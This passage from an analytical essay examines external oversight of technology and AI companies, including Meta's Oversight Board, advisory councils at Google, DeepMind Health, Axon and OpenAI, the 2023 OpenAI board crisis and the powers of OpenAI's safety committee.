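Meta broke no rule by doing this. It may ask the board for an opinion before changing a policy but doesn't have to, and the charter lets the board give uninvited policy advice only as part of a ruling on a case. The board therefore had to respond through its rulings on individual posts. In April 2025 it criticised the changes as "announced hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*.

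The board also made 17 recommendations and ruled on several disputed posts. The Daily Wire's *Meta Oversight Board Fumes As Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives*, drawing on Reuters, reports that it let Meta keep posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms but required the company to remove others that contained racist slurs. A Meta spokesperson welcomed the rulings that left posts up and did not address the rest.

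The episode counts against the view that Meta keeps the board mainly to deflect blame. A company with that aim would have asked the board first, or at least announced that it was going to. Zuckerberg presented the decision as his own, probably in part because he expected credit for it from people who had long accused Meta of censorship. As Argenton and colleagues found, someone who shares a decision may have to share the credit.

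The episode also counts against the view that the board commits Meta to accepting outside judgement. Meta was under political pressure and stood to gain by changing course, which is when an earlier promise of that kind should have made a difference, but the board could not delay the announcement. Meta did later ask for the board's opinion on introducing Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to posts, in other countries. By then it had already chosen the feature to replace fact-checking in the United States.

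### Counting the results

The most often quoted figures come from Meta or the board. Meta's report, Turner (2026), *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, gives the number of recommendations Meta has answered. The adoption rate comes from the board, and Yoshino and Lemos (2026), *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, written by two board members, explains what that rate includes.

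| Measure | Figure | Named source | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings | More than 200 | Engadget | Published decisions on specific moderation disputes, over a little more than five years |
| Recommendations answered | 326 | Turner | All replies up to 31 December 2025 |
| Recommendations adopted | About 75% of more than 300 | Yoshino and Lemos | Adopted in whole or in part, by the board's count |
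| Requests for review | Millions | Engadget | No exact total given |

Even if "millions" means only two million, the board has ruled on about one request in 10,000, so it cannot work as an appeals service for ordinary users. Its defenders would say it was never meant to, because it picks cases that might change a rule for everyone. That makes its recommendations, which Meta can refuse, more important than its rulings.

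In the board's five-year review, Yoshino and Lemos count partial adoption towards the 75 per cent of recommendations that Meta has "implemented", which makes the figure hard to interpret. Partial adoption can fall well short of what the board asked for. For example, in connection with an election in Brazil, the board asked Meta to develop a framework for measuring how well it protects elections, and to publish the figures. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had implemented this, but in October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still had no public measures of whether its work was effective.

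The board's data team asks Meta for proof and publishes its own assessments. But the team is judging the success of the board's own advice, and a simple percentage counts a clearer notification the same as a rebuilt enforcement system. As with the American transport investigators' 82 per cent, a high rate might also mean that the board has learned to recommend only what Meta is likely to accept.

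Douek also objects that the board tracks whether Meta makes a change, when it should be finding out whether the change improves people's lives or protects their rights. Some figures in the five-year review come closer to measuring those effects. After the board persuaded Meta to allow an Iranian protest slogan that can be translated as "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei", Instagram posts containing it rose by 29 per cent across the same group of accounts. After Meta relaxed a rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", widely viewed posts containing it rose by 19.5 per cent. These figures compare posts before and after each change, so news events may explain part of the increases. More posts are not always a benefit, but the figures do suggest that some recommendations changed what large numbers of people could say.

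### Who pays, and for how long

Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019, and the Oversight Board later announced another $150 million. By 2026 the total had passed $280 million. Divided by 200 rulings, that is about $1.4 million each, but this overstates the cost per ruling because some of the money was for future years and the board does other work. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three more years, according to a Reuters report cited in Tolomia (2026), *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*.

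In a March 2026 report on the board, Meta called it an "industry-leading model of independent oversight". The following month, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Platformer's sources said Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly for 2026 and signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs, and Meta was sending the board fewer cases and policy questions.

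Engadget added that Meta had so far paid only half of the money for 2028, a year for which it had already planned to pay less. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had committed to funding the board through 2028 and that nothing had changed. On 28 May the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* a "top-up" that secured the board's operations through 2028. Meta also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases. Carozza gave no amount and mentioned no funding beyond 2028.

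The irrevocable trust worked as its designers intended, since Meta could not punish a ruling by taking its money back. But the trust protects only money already promised, and under the bylaws Meta decides how much to give in future after reviewing the trust's annual reports. Similarly, the military base commissions had real power in each round but depended on Congress to authorise the next one.

Other customers would make the board less dependent on Meta. Its members became interested in advising AI companies, and a source told Engadget that some of those companies had privately said they were open to the idea. The board needs Meta's consent to change its charter or other governing documents, so it raised the idea with Meta in autumn 2025. By April 2026 Meta had not agreed. Its concern is understandable, because board members have spent five years receiving confidential briefings about Meta's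 systems, and Meta now competes with the companies they would advise. The trust's stated purpose covers "one or more online platforms", so its founders evidently imagined that it might serve others. However, the trust also needs Meta's consent for any new company it sets up, so Meta can veto the board's most promising route to financial independence.

The board still criticises Meta publicly, despite the uncertainty about its future and Meta's power to decide whether it survives. In an October 2026 statement, the board criticised Meta for removing an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections. It also criticised restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. It asked why Meta had not put the No Kings accounts under cross-check, a programme the board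 had once attacked for favouring powerful users. The statement did not require Meta to act on any of these points.

### An advisory council and a legal right

Twitter's Trust and Safety Council had much less protection. Twitter set it up in 2016 to get advice on problems such as harassment and child abuse, and it grew to about 100 unpaid independent groups and experts, with no power to make decisions. In December 2022, less than two months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dissolved the council by email shortly before its members were due to meet company staff. The council had no trust fund, protected charter or contracts that could have slowed this down. Meta's arrangements mean that closing the Oversight Board would take years and attract attention, though they do not guarantee that it will last.

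Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can also take disputes about posts and accounts to settlement bodies, a route that does not depend on a platform's goodwill. National regulators certify these bodies after checking their expertise and independence from the platforms. Users pay little or nothing, platforms bear most of the cost, and the law requires platforms to take part in good faith. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, started with money from the Oversight Board's trust, after Meta agreed to the necessary changes in the trust's documents.

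The European bodies cannot force a platform to accept their decisions, so they have less formal power over a post than the Oversight Board does. But Meta cannot close them down, choose the people who certify them or decide that users no longer need them. To have both advantages, a safety board would need a law that secured its existence and made its decisions binding.

### The case for the board and the case against it

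The law professor Kate Klonick spent many hours with the Facebook team that designed the board. In a 2020 article in the Yale Law Journal, she concluded that the board had great potential to give users a part in governing private platforms and a right to fair procedure. Its members' best argument is that Meta has kept both of its central promises, to follow rulings on posts and to answer recommendations, while no other large platform has accepted anything similar. Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies should adopt the same principles.

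Douek, though a critic, accepts much of this. She finds that the board achieved meaningful independence, revealed how Meta's systems work and won reforms that campaigners had sought for years without success. Meta pays for a board that keeps publishing the company's failures, which would be hard to explain if the board were a sham.

Douek's main criticism is that the board has earned respect without doing the hardest part of its job. It relies on international human rights law, which governments wrote to limit their own power, but has not properly explained how those principles should apply to a private company. It has avoided final answers in controversial cases and measured its success by counting changes. Reporters, academics and campaigners treated it as an authority anyway, so it had little reason to do more. Douek also cites harsher critics who urged all the members to resign. Some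 had argued from the start that taking part would only make a corrupt institution look legitimate.

How much credit the board deserves depends on what Meta would have done without it. Since 2024, for example, Meta has told users which specific rule it thinks they broke, and the board counts this among its successes. But the Digital Services Act had already required the largest platforms to give European users reasons for removing their posts. The board had been asking for the change since its early cases, and Meta made it more widely than European law required, so the board and the law may both have contributed. Researchers could learn more by checking which of the board's recommendations were also adopted over the same years by YouTube and TikTok, which had no oversight board.

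## Advisory councils at AI companies

Most outside councils at AI companies cannot order the company to do anything, unlike Meta's Oversight Board, which can at least make Meta restore a post. These councils meet a few times a year, hear about the products the company chooses to show them, and give opinions it may ignore. Critics who accuse AI companies of ethics washing usually have councils like these in mind.

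### The critique and a warning about it

Ben Wagner, a technology policy researcher, made an early version of the argument in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018). Wagner saw companies and governments presenting ethics as a softer alternative to law. Courts can enforce laws against an unwilling company, but a company can choose, interpret and later replace its own ethical principles, which Wagner called ethics shopping. Wagner did not reject voluntary ethics altogether, but thought a serious effort would involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent oversight, explain how it reached its decisions and make clear what happens when its principles conflict with the law.

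The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on a group of 52 experts that wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), he recalled working on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as weapons that choose their own targets. Other members objected to the phrase, and the final guidelines contained no absolute prohibitions. Metzinger concluded that industry encourages ethical debate to delay effective regulation, though he still thought the guidelines were the best produced so far.

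Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, accepted much of this in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). Her examples of ethics washing include powerless councils and in-house philosophers with little say over policy. But she also warned against dismissing all ethical work in technology because companies misuse some of it. Moral philosophy is a way of reasoning about what people owe each other. Critics use it too, because calling a council a sham requires some idea of what the company should have done instead.

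The critique can be tested on a particular council. If it is right, the company will keep control of the council's members and questions, follow its advice only when doing so requires little sacrifice, and bypass or close it once it gets in the way. The company will also gain some protection from regulation.

### Google's council never met

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The eight members included a privacy researcher, a philosopher, a former American diplomat and the head of a drone company. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) set out plans for four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions. It did not mention any right to see documents or what Google would do if the council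 objected to a project.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019), Google hoped the council would help it avoid "press scandals, employee protests, or legal trouble." The council itself caused a scandal and a protest within days. Privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti turned down his seat, saying it was not the right forum for such work, according to AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019). Employees objected to another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Nearly 2,500 of them signed a petition to remove her, according to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*.

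Google closed the council on 4 April, before its first meeting. It said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

This case is weak evidence that advisory councils have no real influence, though people often cite it as proof. Nobody asked the council anything, so nobody knows whether Google would have listened. The better lesson is about how Google chose the members. It picked all eight itself and presented the finished list to employees who had strong views about who should judge Google's ethics. Those employees had more influence over the council than it had over Google. The case also shows that a council can be a poor way to improve a company's reputation, because Google attracted criticism it would have avoided by appointing nobody.

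### DeepMind Health's reviewers could look at everything

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, gave outsiders much more to work with. It began working with the Royal Free, a London hospital group, in July 2015. In February 2016 it set up a health division and announced a panel of nine independent reviewers, including a former member of parliament and the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*.

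DeepMind Health's reviewers could ask any question and reach their own conclusions, according to its *Independent Reviewers* (2017). They met four times a year. In comments to the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society praised the company for giving them unfettered access and their own budget without making them sign non-disclosure agreements. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote a foreword to their first report before reading it. In it, he said the company had chosen people "who could be angry and critical" (quoted in Suleyman and King, 2017, *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*).

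The reviewers published reports in 2017 and 2018, and the company replied to both. For the second, they followed up on their earlier concerns and examined whether DeepMind's products helped patients, how doctors and nurses used them, and how the division intended to make money. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) also published work by specialists, including a review by an outside ergonomics firm. It called on DeepMind to clarify its business model, and its chair, Julian Huppert, wrote that "good enough" was not good enough for a company so close to the health service, as BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) reports.

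The panel's record was weaker on the division's biggest controversy. In 2017 Britain's privacy regulator found that the Royal Free had unlawfully given DeepMind millions of patient records for an app that alerts staff to patients at risk. The partnership began before the panel existed, so the reviewers could not object beforehand. They could examine it afterwards, but the regulator had to decide whether the hospital had broken the law.

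The panel ended because of a reorganisation, not a public quarrel. In November 2018 the company announced that the app, called Streams, and the team behind it would move to Google Health UK, as Royal Free London later told its patients. DeepMind said at the time that the panel had been designed for a British business and was unlikely to suit a global one. Five months earlier, the reviewers had been asking about the division's relationship with Alphabet, Google's parent company. They were right to ask, but they had no say in the reorganisation, which left them without a division to review.

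This was probably the best-equipped of the purely advisory bodies, and it met several of Wagner's conditions. But those conditions mainly cover how oversight should work while it lasts. The reviewers had their own budget and could speak freely, but neither helped them once the company reorganised.

### Axon followed its board's advice until it didn't

Axon makes Taser stun weapons, body cameras and software for the police. The dozen members of its AI Ethics Board were academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, and they saw products long before the public did. Nine of them later wrote in the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) that this early access had let them warn legislators and the public about what the industry was planning.

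For several years Axon often took the board's advice. In 2019 it announced it would not put facial recognition on its body cameras. It also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected, supported legislation to control licence plate readers, and set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products. Some of these concessions may have been easy for Axon, since facial recognition was unreliable and unpopular at the time. But a company that only wanted the board's name on its website would have had no need to withdraw a new product and no reason to support a law that restricted its own industry.

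Axon and its board split over a drone armed with a Taser. The board spent more than a year studying a limited version, which police would use only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot. Its members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and started writing a public report.

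On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and link them to cameras streaming live video. Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The board had never considered using the drones against mass shooters and had for years warned Axon against constant live surveillance. Before the announcement, its members pleaded with the company to hold back. They said Axon also broke a promise to consult them.

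Nine members resigned within days. At least one of them must have been among the four who did not oppose the pilot, so the resignations were about more than losing a vote. The nine wrote that they had always known the board was "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but this time the company had not asked for it.

Axon then paused the project. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports that Smith said it was "unfortunate" that members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Smith claimed that he had wanted to start a public debate. Barry Friedman, one of the nine who resigned, replied that Axon could not have built anything for a couple of years, so it had no reason to bypass the board.

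The pause was a real result for people with no formal authority, though they did not achieve it alone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thanked the many people who had protested on social media and said the plan was thwarted only "for now" (EFF, 2022). That caution was sensible, since by September 2023 Axon had bought a maker of military drones, and the nine members who might have questioned the purchase from inside had left.

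### OpenAI's commission answered a question about charity

In April 2025 OpenAI set up a commission to advise its nonprofit arm. Because the commission was temporary, it does not meet the strict definition of an external safety board, but it shows how much the question given to advisers matters. OpenAI was then trying to restructure its business, and people were arguing about whether the nonprofit should stay in control. OpenAI later described the commission's task as advising on how the company's philanthropy could address "long-term systemic issues". The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* was sceptical of the commission's purpose.

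The four advisers had backgrounds in labour organising, public health, the media and politics, and a former adviser to three California governors coordinated their work. In their July report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (Huerta, Lozano and colleagues, 2025), they proposed a "Philanthropy Corps" to take AI expertise into the field. They also urged OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control and to strengthen the nonprofit's independence and its commitment to safety.

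OpenAI left the nonprofit in control, as it had announced in May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could block its plans. The advisers were therefore asking for something the company had already conceded. The OpenAI board thanked the commission and published its report without promising to adopt it. The recommendations may still be useful as a public standard. Newsday suggested that people might judge OpenAI by them whether or not it accepted them, though others would have to do this because the commission's work was over.

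### OpenAI's well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. One of its eight members, Robert Ross, a doctor and former head of a health foundation, had also served on the nonprofit commission. The company promised regular check-ins and meetings with the teams the council would advise. Some members had already helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the messages it sends when a teenager may be in distress.

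Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI had therefore publicly committed to a product within its new advisers' expertise before they could discuss it.

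OpenAI briefed its advisers in January 2026, and they objected unanimously. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and children to get past the age checks. One adviser mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the advisers it intended to go ahead.

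Data supported the worry about children. OpenAI's age-detection system had at times misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. At that rate, it would have misclassified about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch, and later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely. In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date. On a simple timeline, the advisers objected, OpenAI ignored them, and two months later they got the outcome they wanted.

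Others had also objected. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that engineers could not stop models trained on sexual material from producing illegal scenarios. Some employees thought the product had nothing to do with OpenAI's mission. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", at a time when it faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says the investors' criticism and internal resistance were reportedly the deciding factors.

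The council's objection may still have contributed. OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments, which were close to the advisers' concerns. Their warning also gave everyone else a reason to hesitate, because if OpenAI had launched the feature and a teenager had come to harm, lawyers and reporters would have asked why it had overruled every one of its own experts. Unlike the powerless delegates in the Zurich experiment, these advisers had not made a final choice for which they could be blamed.

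By June 2026 OpenAI's page about the council listed six members. It did not include Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford researcher, or Sara Johansen of Stanford, both of whom Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists as founding members. In August a Dr Sara Johansen spoke for the company as its head of mental health and well-being product policy in OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). If this is the same person, she may now have more influence over products than she had as an adviser, but she is no longer an outside check on them. The page gives no reason for either departure, so it does not connect them to the dispute over adult mode.

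### Newer councils, and advice without a council

Meta announced its AI Wellbeing Expert Council in April 2026 to comment on AI products for teenagers. The council combined members of three existing advisory groups with new experts in responsible AI, and had already helped design a feature that shows parents which topics their children discuss with Meta's chatbot. Meta said its teams would meet the council regularly, but *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (Meta, 2026) contains no promise to publish the council's advice or reply to it. By contrast, Meta has promised to reply publicly to each recommendation from its Oversight Board.

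Some advisory councils are not meant to restrain the company they advise. In 2025, Anthropic formed a council on national security and the public sector, and described its purpose partly as helping the United States and its allies keep a lasting technological advantage. Counting this council as a safety board would make Anthropic's outside oversight look stronger than it is.

Companies also consult many experts outside any council. OpenAI works with more than 260 mental health specialists, and Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (July 2026) mentioned feedback from over 75 clinicians on how its chatbot responds to teenagers. Such consultation probably improves a chatbot's answers more than four meetings a year with eight professors. It also carries less risk for the company, because experts who give feedback separately are unlikely to vote on a product or resign together.

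No prominent council seems to have closed in 2026. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company can let a council lapse by not calling another meeting.

### How well the critique fits

The critics are right that companies control these councils. In all these cases, the company chose the first members, decided what they would advise on, and could keep operating without them. The critics are also right that companies announce councils when they need to look responsible. OpenAI created its well-being council while facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

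Their prediction that companies mainly follow advice that requires little sacrifice fits these cases less well. Rewording a message to parents takes little effort, but Axon gave up product features and OpenAI gave up a product its chief executive had announced, even if its advisers were only part of the reason. The prediction that companies get rid of inconvenient councils closely fits only Axon, which bypassed its board but didn't close it. Google's council closed after a staff revolt, and DeepMind's reviewers lost their role in a reorganisation that may have had nothing to do with their criticism.

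Wagner and Metzinger both center their arguments on protection from regulation, but these histories contain little evidence of it. No lawmaker is on record as dropping a bill because one of these councils existed. Axon's board called for legislation and tried to inform the people who would write it. Companies may still benefit in ways that leave no record, for example if a busy legislator assumes that the experts are handling the matter. But the strong claim that such councils exist to prevent regulation needs better evidence than their weakness.

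Bietti's warning therefore seems justified. Dismissing Axon's board as ethics washing in 2019 would have been a mistake, because over the next three years it changed what the police could buy. But anyone who trusted the board because of that record would have been badly surprised in June 2022.

### Why resignation sometimes works

Advisers without a vote can still put pressure on a company by resigning publicly. The company benefits from their reputations and loses that benefit when they leave. A resignation also shows people who cannot judge a product themselves that someone who has seen the plans finds them unacceptable. Managers who expect this have a reason to compromise before anyone leaves, so even an advisory body can stop some decisions.

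Members of Axon's ethics board were in a good position to exert pressure by resigning. Most of them left together and published a detailed explanation while the drone plan was still in the news. Axon could also drop the plan easily because the drone did not exist yet. The three advisers who resigned over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab did not have that last advantage, because the FDA had already approved the drug.

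At Axon, the resignations succeeded only after the threat of them had failed. Smith went ahead although the members had begged him not to, so either he did not expect them to leave or he thought the plan was worth losing them. Members can also resign only once. Afterwards the company may appoint more agreeable people or nobody, and the former members no longer see what it is planning. OpenAI's advisers objected in January, but no mass resignation was reported. In February the company was still consulting the council on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Whether staying was wiser depends on how much the company listens in private, which the advisers know better than outsiders.

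Publishing criticism is less drastic than resigning, because reviewers can do it every year and keep their seats. DeepMind's reviewers did this and got a formal reply each time. But a critical report puts pressure on a company only if people read it and care, and an annual report on a health app rarely gets as much attention as nine resignations. A non-disclosure agreement weakens both publishing and resigning as ways to apply pressure.

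### Successes that nobody hears about

These cases are known largely because something went wrong. Suppose two councils each comment on 40 plans in a year. One persuades its company to change 15 of them before anyone outside hears about them, and the other changes none. If each council also has one argument that reaches a newspaper, the public will see them as equal failures.

Companies could correct this by describing what they changed on their advisers' advice. OpenAI, for example, has said that members of its well-being council influenced the tone of ChatGPT's messages to parents. But a company has more reason to mention advice that makes it look caring than to reveal that its advisers talked it out of a dangerous product, since it would have to admit that it had considered building one.

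## AI company bodies with formal authority

When Axon's chief executive ignored the company's advisers, all they could do was resign. A few AI companies have given safety bodies stronger powers on paper, such as stopping a release or choosing the directors who hire and fire the chief executive. OpenAI's board used the strongest such power in November 2023, when it dismissed the company's chief executive.

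### How OpenAI's board lost in five days

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and its directors did not answer to shareholders. Investors had bought into a subsidiary that capped their profits and gave them no vote on who ran it. OpenAI had advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The board had six members: Altman, company president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A ranking of boards by legal power would have placed this one near the top.

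On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as the board's chair. Brockman quit the company that evening. According to Caputo, the four directors announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with them, which in their view threatened OpenAI's mission. They gave no examples, even to the staff. Most employees knew Altman much better than they knew the directors, and they had to take sides without any evidence.

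Over the weekend, senior managers and investors pressed the board to take Altman back. The investors had no votes, but they had influence over employees' money. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale was in doubt without Altman, so many employees stood to lose a large payment. Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, also wanted him back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch.

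Microsoft then gave Altman and the staff an alternative to OpenAI. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models, and held a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. It had no seat on the board and had learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Hours after Shear's appointment, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

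On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal, leaving three directors to defend the decision.

These pressures reinforced each other. Employees could threaten to leave at little risk because Microsoft would hire them, and Microsoft could credibly offer to continue their work because it already had the computers and the licence. The directors had the same legal rights as on Friday. But if they had held out, they might have controlled a company with almost no staff while the same people built the same systems at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could stop them, so even a director who cared only about safety could reasonably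 have given in.

Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, and criticised the directors for acting in haste without hearing Altman's side. The company's defence is therefore that the dismissal was a badly handled personal dispute. If so, the episode is weaker evidence of what would happen if a board tried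 to stop a dangerous release.

Toner answered that the loss of trust was itself a safety problem. She said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She and McCauley also wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance cannot reliably withstand pressure from profit incentives. Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, whom Caputo cites, similarly thinks an internal safety body will not survive unless the company's basic structure includes a check on the chief executive's power.

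The directors' silence probably hurt them. Some employees might have refused to sign if they had seen evidence. But a better explanation would not have changed the share sale or Microsoft's licence, both of which gave employees strong reasons to side with Altman whatever he had done.

### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, six months after the crisis, OpenAI's new board created the Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had broken up its long-term safety team weeks earlier and that the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards and listed Altman, who had rejoined the board, as one of the four directors on the committee. Five employees also sat on it, including the heads of the teams whose work the committee was supposed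 to review.

In September 2024, Sam Altman left OpenAI's safety committee and the committee gained the power to delay a launch, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024). The committee's new chair, Zico Kolter, was a machine-learning professor who had joined OpenAI's board a month earlier. The other three members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer.

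In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the committee could delay a launch if the other directors disagreed. In a February 2025 progress report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the authority to delay as the committee's own. At that stage, though, the company could still have withdrawn this authority without asking anyone else.

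### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI lost some of that freedom in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI needed them not to object, and both set conditions. The fullest version of these conditions is in the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

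| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What the terms leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow | OpenAI has no duty to publish the committee's decisions |
| Approval right | A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety matters | The contract goes to the attorney general, with no duty to publish it |
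| Members | The chair cannot sit on the company's board | Other members can sit on both boards, and none has removal protection |
| Information | The chair can attend the company's board meetings and receives what its directors receive | Managers still choose much of what the directors receive |
| Changes to the committee's powers | The foundation must warn the attorney general in advance of any material change | The terms set no minimum notice and require no consent |
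| Control of the company | The foundation appoints and removes the company's directors while it holds a special class of share | The foundation's own board can decide to give up the shares |

The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the thresholds. Otherwise, managers who wanted to launch a risky model could raise a threshold and tell the committee that the model had passed.

OpenAI also agreed that directors of the company may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security matters. This protects a director who votes to delay a lucrative product, but it does less to restrain one who wants to launch. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely argue that humanity benefits from getting a model sooner.

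The memorandum is harder to escape than a company policy because OpenAI cannot end it without California's written agreement, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. This brings in an outsider with legal powers, which the board lacked in 2023. The attorney general has a right to 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or of the company's mission, but only to "advance notice" of unspecified length before the foundation weakens the safety committee. Notice is useful only if the attorney general is ready to go to court. California also arranged regular meetings with the company's senior managers and the foundation's strategy committee, but not with the safety committee.

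The best protection against ignorance is a less noticed clause that requires the company to give the foundation free access to its research, models and employees, as far as the foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The foundation could therefore assign engineers to investigate a model for the committee. If it never does, the committee will have formal authority but will rely on the managers' account of the risks, like the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model.

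### How independent are the members?

All the members are OpenAI directors, and in 2024 heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how a committee of directors could be independent of the company they directed. The 2025 restructuring moved the committee to the foundation, but this answered only part of the objection. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so largely the same people act as principal and agent. The company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers give these directors mandatory annual training on their duties to each board.

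The foundation also has a financial reason to want launches to succeed. After the restructuring, it held about 26 per cent of the business, worth some $130 billion (KPBS, 2025). Halting a release could reduce the value of those shares and so the amount the foundation can give away. OpenAI did not answer the reporters' questions about safeguards for the foundation's independence.

Both states gave the foundation until late October 2026 to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice described this as one of its conditions for allowing the deal. Seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI added Paul Christiano to the foundation's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the foundation and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation says he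 is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is a full member of the foundation's board and of the safety committee.

Christiano's appointment fits the commitment theory, because he is publicly more worried than the company he oversees. On the day he joined, he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he is less of an outsider than members of Meta's Oversight Board have to be. He still advises the US government's AI testing centre, but he has withdrawn from all its work involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government can no longer use his expertise to evaluate any company's models.

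### A veto that nobody has seen

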